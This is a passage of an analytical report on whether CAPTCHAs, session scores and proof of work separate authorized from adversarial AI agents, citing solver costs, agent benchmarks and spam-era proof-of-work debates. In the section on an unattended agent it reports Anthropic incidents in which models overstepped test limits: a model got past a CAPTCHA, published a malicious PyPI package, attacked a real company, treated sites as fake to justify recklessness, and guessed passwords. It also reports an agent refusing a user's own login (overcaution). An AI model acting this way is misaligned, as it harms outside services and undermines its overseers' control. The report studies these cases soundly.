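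Even with that gap, a puzzle could keep out the scraper, because the scraper values admission at only a fiftieth of what the shoe buyer does. If both costs rose sixfold, the shoe buyer would pay 30 cents to pass, while the scraper would give up rather than pay 1.2 cents. But making a puzzle six times as expensive for a model to solve may not make its answer six times as expensive to buy, as the two versions of hCaptcha show. The puzzle is much further from stopping the account thief. It would have to cost the thief more than four times as much as the shoe buyer, but it costs the thief a twenty-fifth as much, which is too little by a factor of 100.

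The six harder types can even produce inverted separation. They would cost the shoe buyer's agent ten to a hundred times five cents, or 50 cents to $5, so it would at best break even. An adversary could instead pay people to solve the puzzles. Wang and colleagues cite earlier measurements of human solving services, which charged 0.5 to 2 cents per puzzle and got 80 to 90 percent right on the first attempt. Even at 2 cents per puzzle, the thief could easily afford to pass.

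Wang and colleagues recommend redesigning puzzles to exploit the models' weaknesses, which they argue would force attackers to build expensive specialized solvers. When they changed an animal-picking puzzle to require more precise clicks and some counting, GPT-5's success rate fell from over 95 percent to zero, and the best model they tested reached 23 percent. But the redesigned puzzle would also stop a shoe buyer whose agent runs on any of these models, because it keeps out machines in general, including those the shop wants to admit.

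### A $3,122 bill and a $6.50 one

In *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) took the redesign much further, creating 27 new types of puzzle, many of which require the solver to follow motion or drag pieces into place. They kept only types that Google's Gemini 3 Flash usually failed in a pilot and that people almost always solved. People with a computer science background then solved 98.8 percent of the puzzles, in an average of 31 seconds. The best model, GPT-5.2, solved 5.9 percent at a cost of about $3,122. Liu and colleagues conclude that automated attacks would be "financially ruinous" whatever the attacker's budget.

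Puzzles can cost attackers much less than the GPT-5.2 bill suggests. GPT-5.2, the most expensive model tested, solved eight of 135 puzzles at about $390 per success. Gemini 3 Flash attempted all 519 puzzles in the full set for $6.50 and solved only about 3 percent of them, or about 40 cents per success. An adversary cares about the cheapest route, and the price of the most expensive model doesn't affect that.

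At about 40 cents per solved puzzle, the scraper stops, the thief keeps about $1.60 and the shoe buyer has about 10 cents left. Even a short wait for the user could use up those 10 cents. In a follow-up test, written hints for each type of puzzle doubled Gemini 3 Flash's success rate to 6.4 percent, which would cut the cost to about 20 cents if each attempt cost the same. Nearly all the improvement came from a few types, and on one of them the success rate rose from 15 to 100 percent.

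Hiring a person would be cheaper still. At a hypothetical wage of $3 an hour, a 31-second puzzle would cost about 2.6 cents. Not all human customers find these puzzles easy, either. In a second study, eight people without a technical background solved 85 percent of them, and the oldest participant solved two-thirds.

### Scores from later in 2026

Several later results make it risky to call any type of puzzle hard for AI. *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Ant Group, describes a model trained to operate screens. The model solved 54.5 percent of 319 puzzles from 15 of the 27 Next-Gen types, while the best general model in the same test solved 20.4 percent. Because the test left out 12 types, neither score is directly comparable to GPT-5.2's 5.9 percent, but the gap between the two models shows how much difference training can make.

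Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *CaptchaArena*, trained a much smaller model on 20 types of puzzle, including all six that Wang and colleagues had classed as hard. The model solved 71.7 percent of puzzles on the first attempt, compared with 94.1 percent for people. Four types account for most of the remaining gap.

Before its training, the same model solved only 11.4 percent, often failing because it never pressed the submit button. A low score can therefore reflect a fairly trivial failure that training removes. Zhang and colleagues also released their trained model and data, so another operator wouldn't have to pay for that training.

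Scores for a single model vary just as widely. In *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90 percent of puzzles across ten types on uncluttered pages. Ant Group's *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* lists scores of 2.8 to 25.9 percent for the same model on five other puzzle sets. The puzzles differ, but the testing methods probably matter too. Song and colleagues let the model see the page again after each action, while at least one of the Ant Group tests used fixed screenshots and required the complete sequence of actions at once.

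Two studies used puzzles from dark-web sites. *Breaking Darknet CAPTCHAs with general purpose LLM* (Fehrensen and Hubler, 2026) reports a system that solved three types, including a rotation puzzle, more than 90 percent of the time, though one of the tests had only ten examples. In *DarKnight* (2026), several models solved more than 80 percent of a simpler set, but even Claude Opus 5 solved less than 50 percent of the puzzles that combined several defenses. Recent general models evidently still struggle with some puzzles, but that doesn't make those puzzles expensive for an adversary who can train a model or wait for someone else to release one.

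### Rare puzzles and solvers that learn

A site operator might hope to stay ahead by using puzzles new to every solver. Salman and Bicakci (2026), in *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era*, built a solver to test how long such an advantage lasts. It relies on a fast image classifier, calls a slower general model when the classifier's confidence is low, and retains what it learns from the slower model's answers.

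Across 16 kinds of object, it identified 85.4 percent of images correctly and needed the slower model for 30 percent of them. The 85.4 percent is for single images, so it isn't a pass rate for puzzles that show nine images at a time.

The classifier had never been trained to recognize taxis, but given ten images, about as many as two puzzles would supply, it recognized 96 percent of taxis. Boats vary much more in appearance, and with five images it recognized only 48 percent of them. Salman and Bicakci also simulated a year in which the site altered its images every month to defeat the classifier, and the solver recovered each time. A new kind of image therefore gives a site some protection, but possibly for only a few encounters if the objects look alike.

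A scraper that learns to solve a rare type of puzzle pays the high price only at first. Salman and Bicakci list two earlier solvers, built on general models, that cost from 2.4 to 13 cents per puzzle however often they had seen its type. Suppose a scraper pays ten cents each for its first ten answers, then solves the same type for 0.01 cents each. After 10,000 more puzzles, its average cost, including the first ten, is about 0.02 cents per puzzle. The shoe buyer's agent meets the puzzle once and pays ten cents, about 500 times the scraper's average.

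An agent platform that learned the same way could spread the cost across its customers, but its adversarial customers would benefit too, as they would from a shared credential.

### Puzzles meant to let machines in

Other designers have made puzzles that machines pass and people fail, which are useful to services built only for AI agents, such as the social network Moltbook. Several early versions, including MoltCaptcha and ClawCha, ask for things like prime numbers or text with a set number of characters. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) object in *ACAPTCHA* that a ten-line script can meet these demands, so passing proves only that the visitor is automated.

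The aCAPTCHA test checks for three capabilities at once. A visitor must be able to act by sending web requests, reason about text it hasn't seen before, and remember information from one round to the next. In each of three rounds, the visitor reads a passage and answers a question about it before a time limit expires. Later passages refer back to earlier ones, so a program without memory fails.

The time limit is there to exclude people. Xu and colleagues estimate the least time a person needs as

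T_human ≥ L/5 + 0.35 + A/0.9 seconds,

where L is the length of the passage and A the length of the answer, both in tokens. The three terms stand for reading, deciding and typing. With a passage of 1,000 tokens and an answer of five, a person needs at least 206 seconds. By their estimate, a language model reads the passage in under a second and writes the answer in about a quarter of a second. The service can set the limit anywhere between the two.

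A very tight time limit would also reject authorized agents that run on slow hardware or reason at length before answering. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off. An adversary willing to pay for faster hardware would have less trouble meeting it.

Like Xu and Li's similar test, aCAPTCHA can't reveal whether an agent is authorized, whatever the time limit. A test changes the odds only by the ratio of the two types' pass rates:

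odds after passing = odds before × (π_A/π_M).

If authorized and adversarial agents run on equally good models, they pass equally often, so the ratio of their pass rates is 1 and passing doesn't change the odds that an agent is authorized. Xu and colleagues acknowledge in their list of attackers that their design can't exclude a fully capable agent with adversarial intent.

Such a test costs simple scripted scrapers a little money because they must run a language model to pass it. At a hypothetical price of 50 cents per million tokens, the 1,647 tokens that Xu and Li's test used on average would cost about 0.08 cents, less than many solver services charge for an ordinary CAPTCHA.

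### Can puzzles still deter low-value abuse?

A defender of puzzles could reply that they shouldn't be expected to stop an account thief, but that much unwanted traffic earns so little per visit that even a small cost might make it unprofitable. The numbers partly support this.

A scraper that earns 0.05 cents per page would lose money if every page required a new puzzle and each answer cost 0.2 cents. Copying a million pages would cost $2,000 and bring in $500. The scraper would stop, while the shoe buyer's agent could afford even a five-cent puzzle. In this case, a common puzzle does separate the two, even though its answers are cheap to buy.

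But a site rarely poses a puzzle on every page. If one pass covered 100 pages, the scraper would pay 0.002 cents per page and make a healthy profit. To keep the scraper out, the site would have to limit each pass to three pages. A shoe buyer who looks at 20 pages would then face seven puzzles, at a cost of 35 cents. That leaves 15 cents of the visit's value, so the visit is still worthwhile unless the user is waiting. Ten seconds of waiting per puzzle, at the earlier rate of $18 an hour, would add another 35 cents and drive the shoe buyer away.

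The scraper that earns a cent per page can buy an answer for 0.2 cents, which is too little to matter, so the reply depends on puzzles being rare or hard. The table assumes one puzzle per admission, and its costs combine the measurements above with the example's invented values.

| Puzzle | Adversary's cheapest route | Authorized agent's cheapest route | Scraper (1 cent) | Shoe buyer (50 cents) | Thief ($2.00) |
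|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, with answers for sale | 0.2 cents, bought | 5 cents, own model | passes | passes | passes |
| Rare, but within a model's ability | 5 cents, own model | 5 cents, own model | stops | passes | passes |
| Solvable only by people | 2 cents, hired worker | 16 cents, the user's time | stops | passes if the user helps | passes |

The rare puzzle gives the best result because both operators have to use their own models, which the scraper can't afford to do. It works only while nobody sells the answer. If a solver costs $500 to build, nobody will build one for a site whose 10,000 pages are worth a cent each, or $100 in total. If 100 similar sites adopt the puzzle, the pages behind it are worth $10,000 and the solver becomes a good investment. A service with human workers might not need to build anything, and at the half-cent end of the older price range, it would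 let the scraper back in immediately.

hCaptcha may owe some of its protection to being uncommon. It accounts for 3 percent of the sites on which Ousat and colleagues detected one of the four products, and only two of the seven services answer it. However, Turnstile accounts for only 5 percent and six services answer it, so popularity can't be the whole explanation.

A puzzle that only people can solve keeps out scrapers that earn less than a hired worker costs. It also makes every authorized agent depend on its user. Thirty-one seconds of the user's time costs about 16 cents, which the shoe buyer can afford, but the agent has to ask for help and the user has to be there to give it. Otherwise the agent is stuck at the puzzle, even though a thief can get in by paying a worker two cents to solve it.

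## What do AI agents do when they meet a challenge?

The company that built an agent may have already decided whether it will attempt a challenge, although this report has so far assumed that the operator decides by comparing the cost of passing with the value of admission. An agent that reaches a puzzle can try to solve it, refuse, or ask its user to take over. Other software may also answer the puzzle first, so that the agent never encounters it.

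Refusals matter because they don't depend on how hard the challenge is. If the shoe buyer's agent has a rule against solving puzzles, the shop can't get the agent to pass by making the puzzle easier.

### Six agents at seven login forms

Besides testing solver services, Ousat and colleagues tested six AI agents, with their default settings, on the same protected login forms. Browser-Use, Skyvern and Manus run on their makers' servers, BrowserOS and Perplexity's Comet are browsers with a built-in assistant, and NanoBrowser is an extension that works inside a person's own browser. Each agent received a username, a password and an instruction to log in and solve any challenge it met. It had 20 attempts at each of seven forms. The researchers checked every final page by hand instead of accepting the agent's own report.

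The hosted versions of Browser-Use and Skyvern could get past both hCaptcha and reCAPTCHA v2, and both makers document their own CAPTCHA-solving software. Manus and BrowserOS often found the puzzle and started it but couldn't finish. Manus failed all 20 attempts at every form. No agent could solve certain hCaptcha puzzles, including those that involve dragging pieces into place.

Ousat and colleagues conclude that passing depends more on such specialized tools than on how well the agent reasons. Stronger reasoning can even hurt performance. *An AI CAPTCHA solver talked itself out of the right answer* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a solver that overruled a correct answer from a simple script and scored 20 points lower as a result, while weaker models followed their instructions.

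Comet declined every trial, refusing to fill in or submit the login forms and citing concerns about bypassing authentication. Ousat and colleagues attribute the refusals to its safety policy. Because Comet stopped at the login itself, the trials don't show whether it would also refuse a CAPTCHA on a search page. The same caution would also inconvenience a customer who gave Comet their own password.

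Both authorized and adversarial operators can use any of these products. The study treats them as tools that an attacker could use, but a shoe buyer could have written the same instruction. If the shoe buyer and the password tester both use Browser-Use, they pass or fail alike, but if the shoe buyer uses Manus instead, the shop admits the password tester and blocks the shoe buyer. The outcome depends on which products each type of operator chooses, which the study didn't measure.

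### A good record that an operator can reuse

Results differed for reCAPTCHA v3, which scores the session without showing a puzzle. Of the six, only NanoBrowser passed consistently, and it was working in a browser where a person was signed in to an ordinary consumer account.

Ousat and colleagues then tested four agents that they could run themselves, varying the browser and account for each one. With an established account, each agent got past reCAPTCHA v3 on at least 18 of 20 attempts, and the remaining failures came from agents that didn't finish the login. No agent got in without an established account. Results on Cloudflare's Turnstile depended more on how the agent operated the browser.

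Changing the language model didn't affect whether an agent passed the check. Across two agents, each run with four models, the share of logins completed ranged from 55 to 99 percent, but every completed login passed. A better model may therefore finish more tasks, but it has no advantage on this check. A stricter threshold wouldn't separate the agents from genuine users either, because the agents scored just as well.

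Ousat and colleagues found no measurable extra cost per attempt once the account was in place. They already had a suitable account, so their measurements leave out the cost of acquiring one. As with any reusable credential, that cost deters an adversary only if the account loses its good standing before it has paid for itself. The study can't show how quickly an adversary's account would lose its standing, because the study's own logins harmed nobody.

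This kind of check could favor authorized agents, because an agent working in its user's own browser inherits the user's record, while an adversary has to buy or build one. But if the same user gives the same task to an agent on a remote server, that agent may have no record. The check then separates agents by where they run, which is only loosely related to what they intend.

Ousat and colleagues recommend tying trust to a device or account that an attacker can't transfer, which addresses the reuse problem. They also suggest checks that distinguish having an account from automating its use. These checks would catch adversarial agents, but also the shoe buyer's agent, which automates an account with its owner's permission.

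### What developers say their agents do

Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, can operate a user's browser through an extension. According to Anthropic's documentation, it pauses at a login page or CAPTCHA and asks the user to handle it. This works well when the user is watching the screen. But if the user asks it at midnight to buy running shoes on sale and then goes to bed, it waits until morning, when the sale may be over.

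The evidence on OpenAI's ChatGPT agent comes from user reports. PC Gamer's *'This step is necessary to prove I'm not a bot'* describes one in which the agent clicked through a Cloudflare check that only required ticking a box, and another in which it refused to do a CAPTCHA. The agent may treat checkboxes differently from picture puzzles, but two anecdotes aren't enough to establish that.

Companies that supply browsers to agents take a different approach. Browserless says that its system checks each page for CAPTCHAs and solves them without Claude Code having to do anything, and it charges for each success. Claude Code would therefore pause at a puzzle in its user's own browser but might never see the same puzzle through Browserless, in which case its developer's rule about puzzles would have no effect.

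This also makes it harder to define an authorized agent. If the shop forbids automated solving, an agent that uses such a service breaks the shop's terms even though its model never output an instruction to do so. The agent's user may not know that this happened.

Some agents may stop at a simple question, without any puzzle. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier quotes an email from a sender claiming to be an autonomous AI agent. The sender said it had read several sign-up forms but applied to none, because answering a question meant to catch agents would have involved pretending to be human. Nobody can be sure that an agent wrote the email. If agents do behave this way, such a question would keep out honest agents but not those willing to lie.

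A stated policy for one product doesn't show how the same model behaves elsewhere. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports Anthropic's October 2026 disclosure that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around site restrictions during tests and internal use. Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

### An unattended agent that kept trying

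The most detailed record of an agent facing a series of challenges comes from an accident during a cybersecurity test. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models gained unauthorized access to real systems during such tests. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 had to break into a fictional company and retrieve a secret. It was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. As is usual in such tests, the model ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's released products.

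Mythos 5 decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. It needed an account, which required passing a CAPTCHA and verifying an email address. Many email providers also required a phone number. The model spent most of the session on these obstacles.

News coverage differs on the outcome. Capelouto (2026), in *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too*, reports that the CAPTCHA stumped the model. According to a TechCrunch account quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Reveals Rogue AI Agents Hate CAPTCHAs* (2026), the model worked on the CAPTCHA from page 45 to page 140 of the transcript and again from page 480 to page 505, but eventually got through. Those stretches make up about 12 percent of the 1,022 pages. Anthropic's report confirms that the model registered and published its package, which 15 outside systems installed before PyPI removed it within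 the hour. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies scanning for dangerous packages.

The CAPTCHA and the other checks delayed the model considerably, and the runs in these incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours. An operator hoping to earn a few cents would have given up long before that. Mythos 5 carried on because its task seemed to require an account, and nobody was comparing the cost with the benefit. The condition for passing, that the cost is no greater than the value of admission, applies only when whoever decides whether to continue also bears the cost. An unattended agent can keep trying long after its operator would have told it to stop, unless the operator has set a budget.

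The agent in this incident also doesn't fit neatly into either type. It wasn't adversarial in its operator's purpose, because Anthropic wasn't seeking access to PyPI to harm anyone. But it wasn't authorized either, because its conduct went far beyond what PyPI would allow. A service facing such an agent has to treat it as adversarial, even though deterrents aimed at the operator's profits won't work.

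Early in the run, the model noted that PyPI's bot protection suggested it was on the real internet. One step later, it concluded that the internet was probably simulated. Anthropic considers this part of a pattern of biased reasoning. When separate copies of the model saw the results of its actions one at a time, they judged 79 percent of the results to come from real systems. During the run, the model clearly made that judgment for only about 1 percent.

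Plain statements of the rules had more effect than evidence of this kind. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target. When Anthropic replayed the run from several points without changes, the model acted against the company in about 69 percent of replays. This fell to 23 percent when the company's system displayed a notice that access wasn't permitted, and nearly all of those replays involved only reading. With a firmer note from the operator, it fell to zero.

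These effects can wear off quickly. A reminder of the task's limits stopped Mythos 5 in 90 percent of replays when it came right before the next action, but in only 40 percent when it came three steps earlier. A shop that wants agents to respect a limit should probably state it on the page where it applies, not only in the terms of service.

A notice costs the shop almost nothing and may stop an authorized agent from overstepping. But the operator of an account-stealing agent can choose a model that ignores notices, or instruct it to ignore them. A notice is therefore a poor way to tell the two kinds of agent apart, because it turns away only the agents that comply.

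Anthropic thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to attack anything. A safeguard in its coding product that checks each proposed action would have denied 66 percent of Mythos 5's actions, although in replays the model often tried something similar after a block. In a simulated version of the task, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Opus 5 and 33 percent for Mythos 5.1, both newer models. Anthropic warns that these rates are probably too high, because the software running the simulation was trying to provoke misbehavior.

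Milder examples occurred during training. In about 0.025 percent of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model reasoned that a website or application was fake and that reckless or dishonest behavior was therefore acceptable. In some tasks with no working solution, it guessed large numbers of passwords, which would look like credential stuffing at the shop's login page.

Mythos 5's long struggle is weak evidence of how other models would do. In *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (2026), Schneier compares it with unofficial reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed all 48 levels of a browser game made of mock CAPTCHAs, and says it's hard to know what to believe. Both accounts could be true, since even a single model's scores vary enormously from one set of puzzles to another.

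### When passing lowers the odds

Refusals and handovers can reverse the meaning of a pass. Suppose 700 of 1,000 agents at the shop are authorized. Most of them refuse the puzzle, fail it or wait for an absent user, so only 10 percent pass. The other 300 are adversarial and buy answers, so 90 percent of them pass. The shop then sees 70 authorized agents and 270 adversarial ones get through. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a passing agent is authorized is

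(0.7 × 0.1) / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 0.07/0.34, or about 21 percent.

Before the puzzle, 70 percent of the 1,000 agents were authorized. If the site gains $1 from each authorized agent and loses $4 to each adversarial one, admitting every agent without a puzzle would lose $500. Admitting only those that pass loses $1,010, because the puzzle has removed most of the authorized agents and few of the adversarial ones, an outcome called inverted separation.

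The 660 agents that didn't pass are a much better group, since 630 of them, or about 95 percent, are authorized. Admitting all 660 would earn the shop $510. But the shop couldn't announce this policy, because adversarial agents would start failing on purpose.

A pass lowers the odds whenever authorized agents pass less often than adversarial ones, so inversion doesn't require such extreme figures. Let r be the share of authorized agents that refuse, and s the success rate of those that try. The authorized pass rate is then

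π_A = (1 − r) × s.

If adversarial agents pass a challenge 90 percent of the time and authorized agents refuse it more than 10 percent of the time, adversarial agents will pass more often than authorized ones, even if authorized agents never fail when they attempt it.

Handovers reduce the effect but may not remove it. Suppose 20 percent of authorized agents refuse and 50 percent ask their users, and those users respond and pass 60 percent of the time. The remaining 30 percent try the puzzle themselves and succeed 40 percent of the time. Altogether, 42 percent of authorized agents pass. The table compares this case with others, again assuming a 70 percent authorized share.

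| Authorized agents that pass | Adversarial agents that pass | Authorized share of those that pass | Authorized share of those that don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 21% | 95% |
| 42% | 90% | 52% | 93% |
| 90% | 90% | 70% | 70% |
| 100% | 90% | 72% | 0% |
| 10% | 5% | 82% | 69% |

In the last row, hardly any authorized agents pass, but adversarial agents pass even less often, so a pass is still good evidence that an agent is authorized. To detect inversion, the shop therefore has to compare the pass rates of both groups rather than rely on the failure rate of authorized agents alone.

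A shop could try to correct an inversion by stating on the page that agents may attempt the challenge. This might help agents that stop to avoid breaking a rule, but it would not hinder adversaries. Even if every authorized agent then passed, the authorized share of passing agents would rise only to 72 percent. The shop needs 80 percent given these gains and losses, so the adversarial pass rate would also have to fall to about 58 percent.

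### Which observations fit

The company Anon argues in a blog post that CAPTCHAs already keep out the wrong agents, because adversarial agents pass them by using solver services, while agents from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI identify themselves honestly and stop. Anon offers no data on how often either happens.

Several observations support part of the argument. Solver services answer common puzzles almost every time, while Claude Code pauses when it meets a challenge, Comet declined to log in, and Manus tried but never succeeded. Together, these behaviors could easily produce the outcome in the first or second row of the table.

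Other observations count against it. Hosted agents with built-in solving software pass many of the same puzzles, and a shoe buyer can use them. Browserless removes the puzzle before the agent can stop at it. The incidents Anthropic reported show that a model from a company with a cautious policy can persist for hours. If most authorized agents use tools of this kind, they respond to challenges the same way adversarial agents do, and the challenge doesn't separate the two. This wastes effort but doesn't leave the shop with a worse mix of agents than it started with.

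With session scores, authorized agents could even pass more often than adversaries. Suppose 70 percent of agents are authorized, and these work in their users' own browsers and pass reCAPTCHA v3 90 percent of the time. If adversaries buy answers that succeed 23 percent of the time, the average that Ousat and colleagues measured, then 90 percent of the agents that pass are authorized. That share is only 77 percent if adversaries use the best solver service, which succeeds 63 percent of the time, and 70 percent if they acquire established accounts and also pass 90 percent of the time.

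Roundtable's *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents* compares five invisible checks: reCAPTCHA v3, hCaptcha, Turnstile, FingerprintJS Pro and Roundtable's own product, Proof of Human. It finds significant differences in how well they detect bots and AI agents. Roundtable has a commercial interest in the results, and the comparison doesn't cover visible puzzles.

reCAPTCHA would be harmful at the shop if authorized operators used AI agents and adversaries used disguised scripts. All of the scripts would pass. Even if 28 percent of the authorized agents passed, the highest rate consistent with the benchmark, the authorized share of visitors would fall from 70 percent to about 40 percent after the challenge. But adversaries also use AI agents, and the benchmark classifies visitors by their software, not by their operators' purposes.

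Results for a single check can also conflict. *Proof of Human*, Roundtable's article about its product of that name, reports that reCAPTCHA v3 failed to detect OpenAI's agent Operator. In tests by Ousat and colleagues, however, reCAPTCHA v3 turned away every agent that ran without an established account. The tests may have used different browsers and accounts, and Ousat and colleagues warn that reCAPTCHA v3 scores can drift over time and differ between sites.

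The makers of challenges dispute that CAPTCHAs have stopped working. hCaptcha (2026) says its puzzles still work against bots and agents, partly because they raise attackers' costs and slow attacks down. That may be true, and a slower attack helps the shop. But inversion is still possible, because a puzzle that reduces the number of adversarial agents can reduce the number of authorized ones even more.

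None of these studies can provide pass rates for a real shop. Ousat and colleagues used their own test forms and told the agents to attempt any challenge, which removes one of the main reasons an authorized agent might stop. The Anthropic incidents took place in cybersecurity tests where the model had instructions to attack. Combining a pass rate from one study with a refusal from another shows possible outcomes but doesn't measure what agents actually do at a real shop.

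The starting share of authorized agents is uncertain too. Fortune (2026) points out that detection systems count only traffic that identifies itself as automated or matches a known signature. They may miss agents that browse like people.

Services also change the mix of agents that meet a challenge when they offer agents another way in. Fortune lists Visa, Stripe and DoorDash among the companies that have launched command-line tools for agents. If 400 of the shop's 700 authorized agents switched to such a tool, only half of the 600 agents left at the puzzle would be authorized. The puzzle would then appear to attract abuse, although the number of adversarial agents hadn't changed.

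A shop could check for inversion by admitting a random sample of the agents that fail to pass. Normally it learns nothing about these agents, because it sees how agents behave only after it admits them. In the first example, a 5 percent sample of the 660 agents that failed to pass would contain 33 agents, of which about 31 or 32 would be authorized. An adversary would gain little by failing on purpose, since it would have only a one-in-20 chance of admission. But the shop would have to limit what the sampled agents could do, because at the login page even one thief could cost it more than all the shoe buyers bring in.

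## Can proof of work separate the two types?

An agent may refuse a picture puzzle or hand it to its user, but it often never sees a proof-of-work puzzle. The website sends the browser a computation, which runs in the background, and the page opens when it finishes. A developer's rule about CAPTCHAs then has no effect, and the outcome again depends on whether admission is worth the cost of the computation.

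### Slow to solve and quick to check

Proof of work began as a remedy for junk email. In *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, Dwork and Naor (1992) proposed that senders compute a "pricing function" of each message, which takes moderate effort to compute and very little to check. Computing it for many messages together doesn't reduce the work per message. In their example, the sender's computer takes ten seconds to compute the function, and the recipient's takes a hundredth of a second to check the result.

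One simple candidate for proof of work is finding a square root in arithmetic that keeps only the remainder after division by a prime number. If the prime is 23, a square root of 13 is 6, because 6 × 6 = 36, which leaves a remainder of 13. Checking this answer takes one multiplication, but finding it takes several. With a 1,024-bit prime, every known method of finding a root needs roughly a thousand multiplications or more.

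The sender applies the function to the message, the time and the recipient's address, so each answer works for only one email to one person. Dwork and Naor also proposed letting recipients exempt frequent correspondents from the computation, and letting an authority with a secret shortcut process welcome bulk mail for a fee.

Adam Back independently invented a simpler version in 1997. *Hashcash* (Back, 2002) describes the scheme, which uses a hash function to turn any text into a string of bits that looks random. The sender combines the recipient's address and the date with a number, and hashes the result. If the hash doesn't start with enough zeros, the sender changes the number and tries again. Each bit is zero half the time, so k zeros take 2^k attempts on average, or about a million for 20 zeros. The recipient needs only one hash to check the answer, and keeps a list of used answers so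 that nobody can reuse one.

Everyone must compute the same number of hashes, so any difference in cost comes from what each operator pays per hash. Back pointed out that a server using such puzzles would hand out connections roughly in proportion to computing power, which favors whoever has the most processors. Some puzzles cannot be divided among several processors, but Back thought they would help little, since an attacker can give each processor its own puzzle.

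### How much work would stop spam?

Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be. They estimated that people sent 25 billion legitimate emails a day from 260 million computers, or about 100 per computer. Mailing lists accounted for about 40 percent of these and would need an exemption, leaving about 60 per computer.

They first considered a spammer who buys computers. A $500 machine that lasts 1,000 days costs 50 cents a day, and electricity and an internet connection bring the total to about $1 a day. A spammer with 100 machines who wants a profit of $100 a day must earn $2 a day from each. At the going rate of 0.005 cents per email, each machine must send 40,000 emails a day, so a puzzle that takes 2.2 seconds per email would be enough to prevent that profit.

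However, the rate could rise if spam became scarce. Spammers had once charged 0.1 cents per email, and about three emails in 100,000 led to a sale. An advertiser could therefore afford that rate if each sale brought in at least $33.33, and mortgage leads were worth $50. At 0.1 cents, the spammer needs to send only 2,000 emails a day from each machine. To limit a machine to that number, each puzzle has to take 43.2 seconds, since a day has 86,400 seconds.

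A cap of 2,000 messages is 33 times what the average legitimate computer sends. But a spammer would buy fast machines, while other people use what they have. In *On Memory-Bound Functions for Fighting Spam*, Dwork, Goldberg and Naor designed puzzles that depend on memory speed, which varies less than processor speed. A 233 MHz set-top box took only about four times as long to solve them as a 3.06 GHz workstation. That difference reduces the margin from 33 to about 8.

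Laurie and Clayton thought spammers were more likely to hijack other people's computers. The spammer then pays almost nothing per hash, so a harder puzzle can't make spam unprofitable and only limits how much each machine sends. Keeping spam to 1 percent of legitimate email would mean allowing at most 250 million spam emails a day. If spammers had a million hijacked machines, each could send at most 250 a day, or one every 346 seconds.

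| | Spammer buys machines | Spammer hijacks a million machines |
|---|---|---|
| Emails allowed per machine per day | 2,000 | 250 |
| Computing time per email | 43.2 seconds | 346 seconds |
| Margin over average legitimate use | 33, or 8 on slower hardware | about 4 |
| Legitimate senders above that margin | 0.62% | 1.56% |

If the goal were one spam email per thousand legitimate ones, each machine could send only 25 a day, less than half the legitimate average.

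The last row of the table comes from one weekday's records for about 50,000 customers of a large British internet provider. Of these customers, 93.5 percent sent fewer than 60 emails, but a few sent far more. The small percentages in the row describe the heaviest senders, who account for a larger share of legitimate email than of customers.

Hourly limits would affect more people than daily ones, because many users turn on their computers shortly before they write, while a hijacked machine can work all night. The two daily caps, spread over 24 hours, become 83 and 11 emails an hour. Laurie and Clayton found that such limits would inconvenience between 5 and 13 percent of legitimate users. They concluded that proof of work would need a gap of many orders of magnitude between what legitimate users and spammers can compute.

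A 346-second puzzle at the shop would invert the separation, deterring the shoe buyer's agent but not the password tester. If the shoe buyer's user is waiting and values time at $18 an hour, the delay costs $1.73, more than the 50 cents that admission is worth. The password tester's hijacked machine could still make 250 attempts a day. If one stolen password in 200 works, it would break into about five accounts every four days.

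### Charging only strangers

Back read a draft of the analysis and emailed Clayton a reply, *Re: 3. Proof-of-work analysis* (Back, 2004). His main objection was that senders don't need to do proof of work for every message. People mostly write to people they already know, so a system could require proof of work only for the first email to a new recipient and make it much harder.

If each email to a stranger requires a 346-second puzzle, an ordinary sender who writes to strangers in one email out of 20 spends an average of about 17 seconds per email. A spammer writes almost entirely to strangers, so the same puzzle takes close to the full 346 seconds per email, about 20 times as long.

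An online business that writes to many new customers looks much like a spammer, and Back called such businesses a problem for the whole approach. Spammers could also exploit the exemption if software granted it automatically, so Back suggested requiring the recipient to reply or take some similar step first. Even then, Back expected spam to continue in a more targeted form, as paper junk mail does despite the cost of printing and postage.

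Laurie (2004) replied in the same thread that the paper had tested only proof of work alone, and that additions like Back's might change the calculations but would bring many complications. By September, Back accepted that the higher work requirement for first contacts might prevail if spammers had plenty of hijacked machines, in a message quoted in Laurie's *will spammers early adopt hashcash?* (2004). The two sides therefore disagreed less about a uniform work requirement than about whether the exceptions would be workable. Five years later, Adam Shostack still hadn't seen a full refutation of the paper, according to Shostack + Friends Blog's *Will Proof-of-Work Die a Green Death?* (2009).

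### When reputation sets the difficulty

In *Proof of Work can Work*, Liu and Camp (2006) accept that a uniform puzzle fails, and vary its difficulty according to the sender's record. In the simpler of their two schemes, a previously unseen internet address must compute for 350 seconds per email. After 14 emails without any sign of spam, the requirement falls to 10 seconds. If a spam filter flags an email, the requirement returns to 350 seconds for the next 14.

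They assume a filter that catches 99 percent of spam and wrongly flags 1 percent of legitimate email. In their simulation, spammers spend 349 seconds per email on average and legitimate senders 52. Nearly the same figure for legitimate senders follows from a short calculation. An established sender pays the high price only if the filter has flagged at least one of its last 14 emails. For a legitimate sender, the probability is 1 − 0.99^14, or about 13 percent, so the average cost is

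10 + 0.13 × 340 ≈ 55 seconds.

The same formula shows where the difference in cost comes from. Suppose the filter still flags 1 percent of legitimate email but catches less of the spam:

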